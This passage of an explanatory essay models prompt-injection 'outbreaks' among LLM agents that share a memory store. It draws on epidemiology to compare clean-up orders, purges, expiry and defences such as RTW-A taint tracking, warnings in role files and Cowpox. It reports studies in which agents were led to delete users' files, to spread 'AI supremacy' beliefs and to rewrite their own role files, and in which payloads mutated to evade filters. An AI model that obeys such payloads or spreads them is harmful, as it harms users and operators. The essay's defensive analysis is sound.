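| Standard disinfectant and ultraviolet light | 5,178 | 33.9 |
| Bleach | 5,438 | 41.6 |
| Bleach and ultraviolet light | 5,863 | 45.6 |

A case counted only if the new patient acquired the same organism as the previous patient. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and periods, ultraviolet light reduced cases by about 30%, with a plausible range of 2% to 50%. The results for bleach, with or without the light, could be due to chance.

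This trial provides more direct evidence than the worm studies because hospitals changed only the environment, at randomly assigned times. But it isn't strong evidence for ultraviolet light in particular. The trial compared three methods with the standard one without correcting for multiple comparisons, and after a simple correction the main result would no longer meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bleach with ultraviolet light also did worse than standard disinfectant with ultraviolet light, which is hard to explain unless chance played some part. However, hospitals documented using the lamp for only 55% of the patients assigned to standard disinfectant and light, so consistent use might have prevented more cases.

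Adding light made no difference for *C. difficile*, with 30.4 cases per 10,000 days against 31.6 without it. Rooms that had held a *C. difficile* patient got bleach under every method, and bleach kills its spores, so the trial compared two thorough cleanings and can't show what would have happened if hospitals had left the spores in place. The result therefore doesn't show that the model fails, even though *C. difficile* lasts longest on surfaces.

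Cleaning these rooms may have protected other patients too. CIDRAP's *UV-light cleaning shown to cut superbugs hospital-wide* describes a later analysis of the trial, which found modest falls in *C. difficile* and one other target organism across whole hospitals when the selected rooms got ultraviolet light. Non-randomised studies have had mixed results. *Impact of environmental hygiene interventions on healthcare-associated infections and patient colonization* includes a bone-marrow transplant unit where ultraviolet light did not significantly reduce the same two organisms. Zvi, Neely and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficacy of UV-C Disinfection in Decreasing Hospital-Acquired Infections and Bioburden*, report fewer resistant infections on a burns ward that used it.

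BETR may have found a clearer effect than the Bangladesh trial because it treated the place where each patient was about to stay. For agents, the closest parallel is a project folder passed from one agent to the next. Cleaning the folder protects the next agent from what was in it, but that agent can still pick up the payload from messages and other stores, much as hospital patients can catch bacteria from the hands of staff.

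### An amoeba that doesn't need patients

*Naegleria fowleri* is an amoeba that lives and reproduces in warm fresh water, whereas worm eggs don't multiply in soil and resistant bacteria on a bed rail mostly die off. If contaminated water gets into a swimmer's nose, the amoeba can reach the brain and cause primary amoebic meningoencephalitis, which kills more than 95% of patients. *Dynamics of an SEIDW epidemic model for primary amebic meningoencephalitis* (Ramraj and Poornima, 2026) puts the number of reported cases worldwide since 1962 at 381. No one has caught the disease from another person, and patients don't return the amoeba to the water.

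Their model describes the amoebae in the water, W, with one equation:

dW/dt = rW(1 − W/K) − δW − uW.

Here r is the rate at which amoebae reproduce, K is the largest number the water can support, δ is their natural death rate, and u is the rate at which disinfection removes them. The amoebae persist if r/(δ + u) is above 1. Suppose r is 0.2 per day and δ is 0.05 per day. Without disinfection the ratio is 4, and the amoebae settle at three quarters of K. To eliminate them, u has to be above 0.15 per day, and disinfection has to continue until none are left.

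This condition includes nothing about people. Keeping swimmers out of the water would prevent cases, and a perfect drug would save lives, but the lake would be as dangerous the following summer. Ramraj and Poornima assume that patients add nothing to the water, so their conclusion follows from that assumption and doesn't independently test the idea that treating people leaves some reservoirs unchanged. The assumption is well founded for this amoeba, so the case shows that such reservoirs exist.

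A shared store is in the same position when software copies poisoned entries at least as fast as they disappear, but an engineer, unlike a lake manager, can switch off the copying. If the weekly summaries stop, r in effect becomes zero, and the remaining entries disappear as they expire.

The threadworm *Strongyloides stercoralis* is an intermediate case because it can reproduce in soil and also spreads from people to soil and back. It can also reinfect its host from within, as a payload does when an agent's private memory survives a reset. Such cases are harder to analyse, and Winslow, Villanueva-Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of transmission models for soil-transmitted helminth infections*, found only one model of the threadworm's spread among humans in the 47 studies they reviewed.

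### Where agents differ from patients

No drug programme treats everyone at once. Some children miss school, some adults are never offered the drug, and some worms survive it. A company can stop all its agents and restart them clean within minutes, so untreated agents need not reinfect the rest. But if the shared store is still contaminated, it soon reinfects them. In the 50-agent illustration, suppose the engineers reset every agent at the lasting level, when 25 agents are infected and the store holds 900 poisoned entries, and then return to their usual cleaning. About 15 agents are infected after one hour and 21 after two. Roundworm takes about a year to recover to the same degree after treatment.

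The company can also replace the store, either by restoring the database from a copy made before the outbreak or by starting again with an empty one. Nobody can replace the soil of a village, and the Bangladesh trial reached only a small part of each environment. The disappointing results of sanitation trials are therefore a poor guide to what a complete purge would achieve, but a better guide to a purge that misses a store or a payload on an outside website the company doesn't control. Unlike disinfecting a room, replacing a store removes useful notes along with the poisoned ones.

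For cleaning, the most important difference between worm eggs and stored text is that the text need not decay. In the worm model, ten annual rounds of treatment can succeed because eggs keep dying while treatment limits the supply of new ones. If eggs never died, the soil would be at least as infectious after the tenth round as before the first. The same is true of a store of permanent notes, so the disease evidence probably makes cleaning only the agents look more promising than it is. Giving notes an expiry date would provide the decay that the worm model relies on.

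## Choosing what to clean first

Engineers who find both their agents and the shared store contaminated can reset the agents first, purge the store first, or block traffic between the two while they clean. These choices lead to very different results in the 50-agent illustration, where R0 is 2. The comparison below starts from the illustration's lasting level of 25 infected agents and 900 poisoned entries.

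### Four ways to clean up

Resetting all 50 agents at once without cleaning the store lets the outbreak return within hours. The 900 entries initially cause 0.0005 × 900 × 50 = 22.5 infections per hour. The first infection therefore comes after about three minutes, and half of the agents are reinfected within about an hour and a half.

Purging the store once, while infected agents can still write to it, ends the outbreak in only about one case in five. The engineers keep cleaning agents at their usual rate, but before they finish, infected agents write about three new poisoned entries on average, which is usually enough to restart the outbreak. Three entries infect only about two agents a day, and according to the equations it takes roughly three months before even five agents are infected at once, so engineers could easily think the purge had worked. Clancy (2005), in *A stochastic SIS infection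 model incorporating indirect transmission*, describes a similar pattern in animals, where an infection can disappear from the hosts, survive in bacteria from their faeces and later cause a second outbreak.

The result is much better if the engineers stop all agents from writing to the store, purge it completely, and then clean the agents at the usual rate. The payload can then spread only by message, and each infected agent infects an average of 0.2 others. The average number of infected agents falls below one in about 8 hours. After about 15 hours, there is a 95% chance that no infected agents remain, and the engineers can allow writes again.

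If the engineers cut off reads instead, the agents recover just as quickly, because the store can no longer infect them. But after eight hours the store still holds about 890 infectious entries, and the first reinfection would come about three minutes after reads resumed. The entries would take nearly seven months to expire, so the engineers still have to purge the store. They can do this after the agents are clean, when no infected agent is left to write new entries.

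The advice to clean the store first therefore holds only if infected agents can't write to it afterward. Cleaning the agents first can also work if they can't read the store until it is clean. In both cases, the engineers prevent the agents and the store from reinfecting each other until both are clean.

Whether to block reads or writes depends largely on how long the purge takes. Restoring a database from a backup may take only minutes, so pausing writes is enough. If engineers have to search the notes for three days, blocking only writes would let agents keep picking up the payload from entries nobody has found yet. Blocking reads prevents those infections. Either way, the engineers also have to pause any software that copies text within the store, such as a nightly summary.

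### One purge or continuous removal

A single purge doesn't change R0, because R0 depends on rates and not on how many entries the store holds. Each infected agent still writes new entries as often as before, and each entry still infects as many agents.

Mummert and Weiss (2017), in *Controlling viral outbreaks*, modelled livestock diseases that spread both between animals and through a contaminated environment. In their model, disinfecting a farm once doesn't change R0, however thorough the work, while continuous disinfection lowers R0 and makes the virus disappear faster. Similarly, isolating all the sickest animals in a single day doesn't change R0, but isolating them steadily as they fall ill lowers it. For a company, one mass reset of its agents is like the single day of isolation, and a faster cleaning routine is like steady isolation.

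Mummert and Weiss also simulated avian influenza among 10,000 turkeys. Even thorough disinfection prevented almost no infections, because the birds quickly contaminated the farm again. The agents in the illustration recontaminate the store more slowly. After a purge, the 25 infected agents take about 48 minutes on average to write their first new poisoned entry, so engineers may have time to reset the agents' prompts before that happens.

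Continuous removal works by raising ξ, the rate at which entries leave the store. A search would have to find and delete just over 4% of the remaining poisoned entries each day to cut the average life of an entry to the 13 days needed in the illustration. If it removed half of them each day, R0 would fall to about 0.28, and the 900 entries would drop to fewer than one in about ten days while agents kept reading and writing.

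These figures assume that every poisoned entry is equally likely to be found each day, but an entry that a filter misses one day will probably get past it the next. Suppose the search cannot detect some entries and deletes half of the rest each day. R0 then stays below 1 as long as fewer than about 42% of new entries are undetectable.

Even that may be too optimistic. Infected agents tend to copy the text that infected them, so a version of the payload that escapes the filter is likely to produce more entries that escape it, and its R0 is still 2. Janson and colleagues studied two viruses competing for the same people and the same shared resource. They showed that the two can't persist together if one spreads better or clears more slowly, and they expect the stronger one to displace the other. A filter that removes only one wording of a payload could therefore let another wording take over.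 The engineers can reduce this risk by shortening the life of all notes, since expiry doesn't depend on recognising the payload.

### The chance that a leftover restarts the outbreak

According to the equations, any infection left after cleaning eventually restores the full outbreak when R0 is above 1, but in reality the remaining infection may die out by chance first. Epidemiologists calculate how often that happens using a branching process, which treats each infection as the start of its own line of descendants and gives the probability that the line dies out.

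Infected agents and poisoned entries left after a cleanup need to be treated separately here. *Estimating the probability of an extinction or major outbreak* (2014) uses a branching process with two types, infected hosts and the pathogens they shed. Let q_I be the probability that an outbreak starting from one infected agent dies out, and q_E the same probability for one poisoned entry.

One of three things happens next to an infected agent. It infects another agent by message at rate β, writes a poisoned entry at rate a, or gets cleaned at rate γ. If it infects another agent, there are two infected agents, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q_I². If it writes an entry, the agent's line and the entry's line both have to die out. If an engineer cleans it first, its line is over. Weighting each outcome by its rate gives

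q_I = (βq_I² + aq_Iq_E + γ)/(β + a + γ).

A poisoned entry either infects one of the N clean agents, at a total rate of bN, or leaves the store at rate ξ. Therefore

q_E = (bNq_Iq_E + ξ)/(bN + ξ).

If software also copies entries inside the store, the top of the second fraction gains ρq_E² and the bottom gains ρ.

Setting both probabilities to 1 always solves the equations. When R0 is above 1, a smaller solution also exists and gives the true probabilities. In the illustration, these are about 0.94 for q_I and 0.48 for q_E, so a single missed agent has about a 6% chance of restarting a lasting outbreak, and a single missed entry has about a 52% chance. The entry is more dangerous because it lasts long enough to infect 18 agents on average, each with a 6% chance of starting a lasting outbreak.

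With several leftovers, the probabilities of each dying out multiply. *Transmission of multiple pathogens across species* (2024) applies this rule to disease outbreaks and warns that the approximation fails once infections are common. For 25 infected agents and an empty store, the rule gives a 0.94^25, or about 21%, chance that the infection dies out, the one case in five mentioned earlier. The true chance is slightly higher, about 23%, because half of the agents are already infected and messages have fewer clean agents to reach.

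A formula meant for infections without an environmental route would give a very different answer. It puts the probability that an outbreak starting from i infected individuals dies out at (1/R0)^i, which is about one in 34 million for an R0 of 2 and 25 infected agents. *Estimating the probability of an extinction or major outbreak* limits the formula to cases with only one type of infectious individual. The illustration doesn't meet that condition, because most infected agents never write a poisoned entry, and R0 reaches 2 only because the few that do can cause many infections.

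A missed host can be worse than a missed entry. Hridoy, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens*, applied the same method to a fungal disease of snakes and found that, on average, outbreaks that began with contamination in the environment died out more often than those that began with an infected snake. At average rates, ignoring the seasons, the equations give an outbreak about a 31% chance of dying out if it starts with one unit of fungus and 27% if it starts with one infected snake. The fungus lasts about 15 days in the environment, roughly as long as a snake stays infected, and an infected snake infects more than three others directly. In the illustration, by contrast, a poisoned entry lasts 360 times as long as an infection. If notes expire within hours, or agents infect each other mostly by message, a missed agent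 might be the greater danger.

Hridoy and colleagues also found that an infection is more likely to die out if it arrives when snakes are less susceptible, or when conditions are about to get worse for the fungus. Similarly, a company with quiet weekends could reopen its store on a Friday evening, so that any infected agent the engineers missed would have little to read or write before they cleaned it. This helps only if cleaning doesn't also slow down at the weekend. It also does little about a missed entry, which will probably still be in the store on Monday.

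### How complete a purge has to be

In the illustration, a purge that removes 99% of the poisoned entries leaves nine. Even if every agent is clean, the chance that all nine lines die out after writes reopen is 0.48⁹, or about one in 700. For a 95% chance of success, the purge can miss no more than about one poisoned entry in 9,000 on average. Few search methods are likely to be that reliable, particularly when the payload survives in summaries with different wording.

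When R0 is below 1, the leftovers are certain to die out, and a 99% purge is good enough. This can still have drawbacks, as shown in the next table, which changes only how long entries last and keeps the illustration's other rates.

| Average life of an entry | R0 | Chance that one missed entry restarts a lasting outbreak | Total infections from one missed entry if it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|---|
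| 30 days | 2.0 | 52% | Varies widely |
| 20 days | 1.4 | 30% | Varies widely |
| 10 days | 0.8 | 0 | 30 on average |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 0 | 6 on average |
| 2 days | 0.32 | 0 | About 2 on average |

Nine leftover entries with an average life of ten days would cause about 270 more infections and take about three months to dwindle to fewer than one. If their average life were five days, they would cause about 54. Engineers who can't be sure of a complete purge should therefore aim for an R0 well below 1, at least until the leftover entries are gone.

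The same probabilities give the risk of a restart when the engineers purge the store and reset every agent but can't do both at once or block any traffic. If the steps are 30 minutes apart and the engineers purge first, infected agents write an average of about 0.5 entries before the reset, and the outbreak restarts in about 25% of cases. If they reset first, the store infects about nine agents before the purge, and the outbreak restarts in about 43% of cases. With a minute between the steps, the risks are about 1% and 2%.

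Once an outbreak has reached its lasting level, purging the store before resetting the agents is safer whatever the rates, as long as entries don't copy themselves and the gap between the two steps is short. Early in an outbreak, when the store holds fewer entries for each infected agent, the two orders are about equally risky in the illustration. A company that can reset all its agents within minutes should probably worry more about completing both steps than about their order.

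### What the measures cost

Stopping writes prevents agents from saving what they learn. If each of the 50 agents normally saves one note an hour, a 15-hour pause affects 750 notes. Agents could save these notes to a queue that no agent can read, so the company wouldn't have to lose them, but about three would carry the payload. If the engineers released the queue unchecked, the outbreak would be about as likely to return as after a purge with no pause in writing. They could instead discard every note from an agent that turned out to be infected, or shorten the pause by resetting all agents straight after the purge. The reset would interrupt the agents' work.

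Agents can also still infect each other by message after writes are stopped. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested different permission settings on an unnamed agent platform. Infected agents that couldn't write files didn't keep the payload but still passed it on by message, while those that couldn't send messages kept it but couldn't spread it. Only a minimal setting blocked both, and it also prevented the agents from doing their normal work. Stopping writes is therefore enough only where messages can't sustain an outbreak by themselves, as in the illustration.

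Discarding the store is the surest way to remove every poisoned entry, but it also removes the useful ones. The usual compromise is to restore a backup from before the outbreak, but after a slow outbreak this loses many recent entries. In the illustration, an outbreak that starts from one poisoned entry takes about six months to reach half its lasting level, so a backup that is certainly clean would lack at least six months of entries. A newer backup would keep more of them but might include a few poisoned ones, and just three would restart the outbreak about nine times in ten.

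A drastic clean-up can also do more damage than the infection. In one of Mummert and Weiss's simulations, 1,399 turkeys died when farmers did nothing, and 4,174 died, including the culled birds, when farmers culled every infectious bird on the fourth day. Mummert and Weiss add that mass culling may still make economic sense, for instance because farms can't export poultry until the virus is gone. A company whose infected agents only add a strange sentence to their notes might reasonably keep its store and remove the payload gradually. If the agents are leaking customer records, wiping the store may do less harm, even if the company loses six months of notes.

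Shortening retention is less disruptive on any one day, but the disruption continues. If notes last ten days on average instead of 30, the store holds about a third as many, and agents have to solve some old problems again. The loss is small if most notes concern temporary matters, such as a delivery delay. The company could move lasting knowledge into a handbook that agents can read but only staff can change. Staff would have to check each note before adding it, because a poisoned note in the handbook would never expire.

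Zha and Wang suggest deciding separately for each kind of file whether to block writes, reads or what an agent does after reading, based on how much each would disrupt the agents' work. Blocking writes to the files that define an agent's role disrupts little, because agents rarely have good reason to change them, but blocking writes to a project folder would stop the project. Finding the least disruptive combination for a whole system is too hard to calculate in general, so they assign a fixed rule to each kind of file. They discuss the disruption but don't measure it.

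### Limiting how stored text re-enters an agent's decisions

RTW-A, the defence that Zha and Wang built from these rules, is less drastic than cutting off all reads. The runtime, which is the software that carries out an agent's file operations and other actions, labels a file as tainted if its text came from an untrusted source or from an agent that had read such text. An agent that can still take high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents or changing shared files, may not read a tainted file.

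The rule covers only what Zha and Wang call exposed reads, in which a file's text reaches a language model or something else that acts on it. An ordinary program may still open a tainted file if it returns only a limited result, such as an error code or whether the format is valid. This is useful for a purge because a simple program can search for poisoned entries, by comparing text or checking where each note came from, without becoming infected. An agent doing the same search would have to read the entries and could become infected itself.

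Agents can't avoid reading some untrusted text, such as emails and web pages. RTW-A allows these reads, but the runtime then blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The agent can still summarise or classify what it has read. It regains its full abilities only after a check outside the model clears the text or the agent starts with a fresh context.

Agents can save anything to a waiting area, but the runtime moves an item into trusted long-term memory only if its format, source and scope are approved, its authority is limited and it has an expiry date. Free-form instructions for future sessions fail this check. While running, agents also can't change the files that define their identity and policies.

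In the store equations, RTW-A mainly lowers b, the rate at which a poisoned entry infects a clean agent. If every poisoned entry is labeled and the runtime enforces the rule, b is zero for agents that could pass the payload on. RTW-A also lowers a and β, because an agent that has read untrusted text can't freely write to shared files or message others. The expiry dates raise ξ for trusted memory.

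Zha and Wang prove that under RTW-A, attacker-controlled text can't complete the sequence of entering a file, reaching an agent from it and causing a high-risk action. The proof considers two routes. If the text comes back from a file, the runtime denies the read. If it arrives directly from outside, the runtime allows the read and then denies the high-risk action. The argument depends on several assumptions:

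- Every exposed read and every high-risk action goes through the runtime.
- Labels last from one session to the next and stay with a file when its name changes.
- The system starts with a reliable division between verified clean files and everything else.
- Anything written by an agent that has read untrusted text gets a label, and the model can't remove it.

The starting division is the hardest assumption to meet during an outbreak. In the illustration, the 900 poisoned entries were in the store before anyone installed the defence. If the engineers declared the existing store clean, agents would keep reading those entries with their full abilities, and the new notes the agents wrote wouldn't get labels either. The engineers would have to treat the whole store as tainted until they had checked or replaced it. A shared database would also need a label for each note, because if the whole database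 had one label, a single poisoned note would put all the others off limits.

Ending an outbreak takes much less than the proof requires. In the illustration, if the labels miss a third of poisoned entries at random and the defence has no other effect, the store's part of R0 falls from 1.8 to 0.6. That brings the total down to 0.8, which is below 1, so the outbreak dies out. As with filters, this result doesn't hold if the misses aren't random, for instance if one program copies notes without their labels.

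Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of the three agent platforms they studied. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they don't say how many trials they ran or how much the checks slowed the agents. They acknowledge that the limits on memory may make it less expressive.

The effect on ordinary work could be larger in a company like the one with the support tickets. Its agents start every ticket by reading a customer's message, which is always untrusted. Under a strict reading of the rules, an agent would then need approval to send its reply or to save a note that other agents can read. If 50 agents each handled one ticket an hour, staff would have to approve at least 50 actions an hour. A company might accept that for the day or two of a clean-up, but probably not permanently.

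## Giving cleaned agents temporary protection

When engineers clean an agent, they can also protect it temporarily, for instance with a warning in its standing instructions or a filter that recognises the payload. This defence takes less work than approving every risky action. In the SIRS model of the 50-agent illustration, a day of such protection makes the outbreak much smaller but does not end it.

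### The SIRS model with a store

Let S, I and R now be the numbers of susceptible, infected and protected agents, which add up to N. Cleaned agents go into R and lose their protection at rate ω:

dS/dt = −(βI/N + bE)S + ωR

dI/dt = (βI/N + bE)S − γI

dR/dt = γI − ωR

dE/dt = aI + ρE − ξE

The protection doesn't change R0, because R0 describes the start of an outbreak, before engineers have cleaned any agents. El Khalifi and Britton (2022), in *Extending SIRS epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity*, make the same point about diseases. *SIRS epidemics with individual heterogeneity of immunity waning* (2023) finds that the threshold also stays at R0 = 1 when some people lose immunity faster than others. In the illustration, R0 is still 2, so the outbreak can last.

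What changes is the lasting level. Each infected agent then causes exactly one new infection, which happens when N/R0 agents are susceptible. The rest are infected or protected. Agents gain protection at rate γI and lose it at rate ωR, and these have to balance, so there are γ/ω protected agents for each infected one. The infected share is therefore

(1 − 1/R0)/(1 + γ/ω).

If protection lasts 24 hours on average, γ/ω is 0.5 × 24 = 12. Of the 50 agents, 25 are susceptible, about 23 are protected and about two are infected. The table shows the lasting level for other lengths of protection.

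| Average protection | Infected agents | Poisoned entries | New infections per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 900 | 300 |
| 2 hours | 12.5 | 450 | 150 |
| 24 hours | 1.9 | 69 | 23 |
| 7 days | 0.3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

A day of protection prevents more than 90% of infections, which may be reason enough to use it. But the outbreak can easily look finished while it is still going. Someone who checked all 50 agents at a random moment would find none infected about one time in six, even though the store still held about 69 poisoned entries. In the last two rows, the numbers are so small that the outbreak would probably die out by chance eventually.

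The number of infected agents also falls much faster than the number of poisoned entries in the store. If engineers start protecting cleaned agents when 25 agents are infected and the store holds 900 poisoned entries, fewer than four agents are infected half a day later. The store still holds about 890 poisoned entries then, and takes more than four months to get down to 100.

Protection can also make the effect of a purge harder to predict. *Some simple rules for estimating reproduction numbers* (2018) shows how to estimate, once an infection has settled at a lasting level, whether direct contact could sustain it without the reservoir. The engineer divides the share of infections that don't come from the reservoir by the share of agents that are susceptible. In the illustration, the store causes 90% of infections and half the agents are susceptible, which gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so messages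 alone can't keep the payload going. If the store still caused 90% of infections but only 5% of agents were susceptible, the result would be 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the outbreak would continue even after a perfect purge.

### How long protection has to last

Suppose the engineers reset all 50 agents at once and protect them for exactly 24 hours. The store infects no agents that day, but only about 30 of its 900 poisoned entries expire. When the protection ends, about 870 remain, and reinfection starts within minutes.

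The engineers would have to protect every agent for about 200 days to outlast the oldest entry. If the software deleted each note at exactly 30 days, a month would be enough. One day of protection is too short in either case, and is more useful as time to purge the store.

If protection lasts 24 hours only on average, the engineers have less than 24 hours before the first reinfection. If agents lose protection at random, about two of the 50 lose it in the first hour, and with 900 entries in the store, the first reinfection comes after little more than an hour.

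Protection that never lapses can end the outbreak by itself, because it permanently reduces the number of agents that an entry can infect. If a share p of the agents has it, each infected agent causes at most R0(1 − p) new infections. In the illustration, this falls below 1 once at least 26 of the 50 agents have lasting protection. The unprotected agents then benefit too, but slowly. The poisoned entries would take years to disappear with 26 agents protected, and about ten months with 40.

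If the protection sometimes fails, more agents need it. *Cholera transmission dynamic models for public health practitioners* cites a cholera vaccine that gave 65% direct protection over five years. An equally effective defence would have to go to 39 of the 50 agents instead of 26.

Protecting only some of the agents also can't end an outbreak that the store sustains by itself. *Mathematical Modeling of Endemic Cholera Transmission* argues that vaccinating enough people, though not everyone, could eliminate cholera from Haiti, which has no obvious natural reservoir, whereas in Bangladesh the bacterium lives naturally in the Bay of Bengal. *Impact of a multi-pronged cholera intervention in an endemic setting* modelled a programme in the Congolese city of Kalemie and estimated that it prevented about 5,300 cases, which it considers modest. It concludes that vaccination has little effect where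 an environmental reservoir constantly exposes people, partly because many of them are already immune and gain nothing from a dose. A store that copies poisoned entries at least as fast as it loses them resembles the Bay of Bengal, so any unprotected agent remains at risk.

Engineers can turn temporary protection into lasting protection by renewing it. El Khalifi and Britton calculate how much vaccine a population needs each year to stay below the threshold. In their simplest model, applied to the illustration, engineers have to renew the protection of just over 25 agents a day if they can tell which agents have lost it. If they can't tell and pick agents at random, they need just over 50 renewals a day, or about one per agent. That is little work if a script does it, but the renewals have to continue until the last poisoned entry is gone.

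### What a short warning achieved

All this assumes that a defence can protect an agent almost completely. The most direct evidence for that assumption comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL. The study covers payloads that spread by persuasion in ordinary messages between agents. Some promoted a belief, such as the importance of protecting whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. Others led agents to perform actions ranging from creating a text file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

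The main experiments connected agents in pairs, with up to ten turns each to exchange messages. Each agent had its own computer environment and files. One file described the agent's role, and the software loaded it into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session. After each meeting, the researchers wiped the agents' contexts but kept their files, which is like cleaning an agent without cleaning its private memory. They then paired the newly infected agents with clean ones.

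All four action payloads kept spreading. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second step, then stayed roughly constant. The rate depended heavily on where an agent had saved the payload. The 88% of infected agents that had it in the role file passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it only in other files passed it on in 17% of meetings, and when they didn't, it was usually because they never tried. Restoring the role file at each reset would probably have prevented most, but not all, of the spread.

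Payloads that promoted a belief often changed as they passed between agents. In chains of up to ten steps, some lost much of their original message but infected new agents as often as before. One that began by promoting American dominance ended up being about the agents' dependence on their own software. Agents retold the message in their own words and mixed it with what their role files already contained. Payloads that agents copied word for word changed much less.

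Papadopoulos and colleagues also placed six agents in a team that shared a coding project and a set of files. One infected agent could only send private messages. Harmful beliefs spread less well than benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the payload about AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 did not. When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, the payload seldom spread beyond that teammate.

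The researchers then added a short paragraph to the role files of the clean agents in the paired experiments, warning them that ideas designed to spread themselves were in circulation and telling them not to pass such ideas on. None of the action payloads spread to agents with this warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its own role file. Agents with a task were also less likely to spread the payload, mostly because the task distracted them. Agents with an empty role file were more likely to catch it.

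To test the warning against an attacker who knew about it, the researchers ran an automated search for payloads that could overcome it. In more than 150 attempts, no payload spread beyond the first warned agent, and the one successful version of the advertising payload infected that agent about 5% of the time. They ran this search only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they don't rule out that a more sophisticated method could succeed.

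These results are much better than those of AgentWorm, where the strictest security instructions only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. If a warning lowered both infection rates in the 50-agent illustration by that proportion, R0 would fall from 2 to about 1.14 and the outbreak would continue. The two studies used different models and routes of infection, so the wording of the warnings may explain only part of the difference. It is also unclear how well either result applies to a shared store. The warned agents in *Mind Viruses* received the payload in a message from a stranger, which an agent may trust less than a note in its company's own database. Describing the messages as coming from a social network reduced infections considerably, even without a warning.

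### The search for spread on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such payloads on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with about 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign, which left about 700,000. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model check, to narrow these to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed designed to spread themselves. Finally, they looked for similar posts by other agents.

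They found several attempts but no clear case of a payload that passed from agent to agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts posted at matching intervals and produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the instructions and reposted, but activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped. Another attempt, built around an invented religion, attracted more independent posts, and some continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. Fewer than ten posts by other agents included its installation instructions. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reached a similar conclusion from the timing of posts. Agents working alone post at regular intervals, which human prompting disrupts, and Li found that humans had driven most of the network's viral stories.

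*Mind Viruses* also reports an experiment on a small private copy of Moltbook. An agent that read a poisoned post sometimes became infected, but its own posts were too diluted to infect the next agent. Only a payload that used a conventional script to overwrite the agent's role file completed a full cycle of infection, in about 60% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4. The copy was much smaller than the real network and stayed unchanged while each agent read it.

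The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Their payloads took a lot of effort to produce, often failed on other models and were easy to defend against. An attacker can often do as much damage by compromising a single agent or flooding a network with posts as by starting an outbreak. The researchers expect the risk to grow as companies connect more specialised agents. They also caution that once a large share of a network is infected, operators may have to reset most of the infected agents at once to stop the payload returning, unless something like the warning makes the agents immune.

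### Protection that spreads between agents

Adding a warning requires access to every agent that needs it. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a defence for networks where the defender controls only a few agents. They used the same kind of simulation as Agent Smith, with 128 agents that exchange images from private albums. When one of the defender's agents detects the harmful image, it creates a harmless one that agents are more likely to retrieve in the same situations. Agents then pass on this image instead, so protection spreads by the same route as the infection.

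With four defending agents, about 3% of the total, Cowpox cured more than 95% of the infected agents. By round 50, at most 3% of agents were still misbehaving, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. Cowpox did less to prevent infection, and between 84% and 92% of agents had caught the payload by round 32, because the cure can't start to spread until a defending agent meets the infection. With 16 defending agents, the peak infection rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40%.

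The detector missed 12.5% of harmful outputs on a single check, but it didn't have to be very accurate because the defending agents usually saw the image several times.

The Cowpox paper also proves that the infection disappears if protected agents convert infected ones faster than infected agents convert protected ones. The proof assumes a large population that mixes at random and chat histories so long that agents don't recover on their own. Its equations have no term for losing protection, but in the simulation an agent loses protection when its album drops the harmless image. Agents with smaller albums dropped the image sooner, and more of them became infected over the whole run. The researchers tested the method in one environment and acknowledge that other systems would need a modified version.

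The same idea could work in a shared store. A harmless entry that agents retrieve instead of the poisoned ones would lower b even before anyone had found the poisoned entries. Staff would have to exempt the harmless entry from expiry so that it outlasted all the poisoned ones. If it expired at random like any other note, at least one of 900 poisoned entries would almost certainly still be there when it disappeared.

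### Why protection lapses or falls short

A warning disappears at the next restart if engineers add it to the running agents but not to the configuration they restart from. In a company that restarts each agent about once a day, as in the illustration, protection then lasts about a day. Cleaning an agent can also remove the warning, since it usually means restoring the original configuration. New agents created from an old template lack the warning too. Peak, Reilly and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonging herd immunity to cholera via vaccination*, describe a similar problem in vaccinated communities, where people moving in and out and the waning of the vaccine can each shorten the whole group's protection.

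The payload may also change until the defence no longer detects it. In 20-step runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found altered versions of two of their four action payloads that infected agents more often than the originals. A filter that matches the original wording could miss these versions. A general warning about self-spreading ideas should work better, because every successful payload in the study contained explicit instructions to pass it on. The search method was unlikely to produce subtler payloads, so the warning remains untested against them. In a test of Cowpox, a payload adapted to its cure appeared at round 65 and caused a second, much smaller wave of infections.

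Changing the model can remove protection even if the instructions stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action payloads even when its own role file contained them, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that switched from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 would lose a defence it might not have known about. Because the search against the warning used only one model, engineers should test the warning again after each change of model.

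An agent with stored instructions to follow the advice in its company's database may also put those instructions ahead of the warning when it reads a poisoned note. The agents in *Mind Viruses* could edit the file that held the warning. A company can prevent such edits by keeping the warning where only staff can change it, but the agent may still disregard it.

Protection may also weaken gradually instead of failing all at once, for instance if a warning has less influence as the agent's context fills with other text. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used fresh agents and did not test long contexts. El Khalifi and Britton considered a disease with an R0 of 5, a one-week infection and immunity equivalent to one year of full protection. Staying below the threshold requires 0.81 vaccinations per person per year if immunity ends suddenly, 1.25 if it declines steadily and 2.14 if it declines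 exponentially. Engineers who assume that a warning works fully until it fails could therefore renew it less than half as often as they need to.

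## Judging that the outbreak is over

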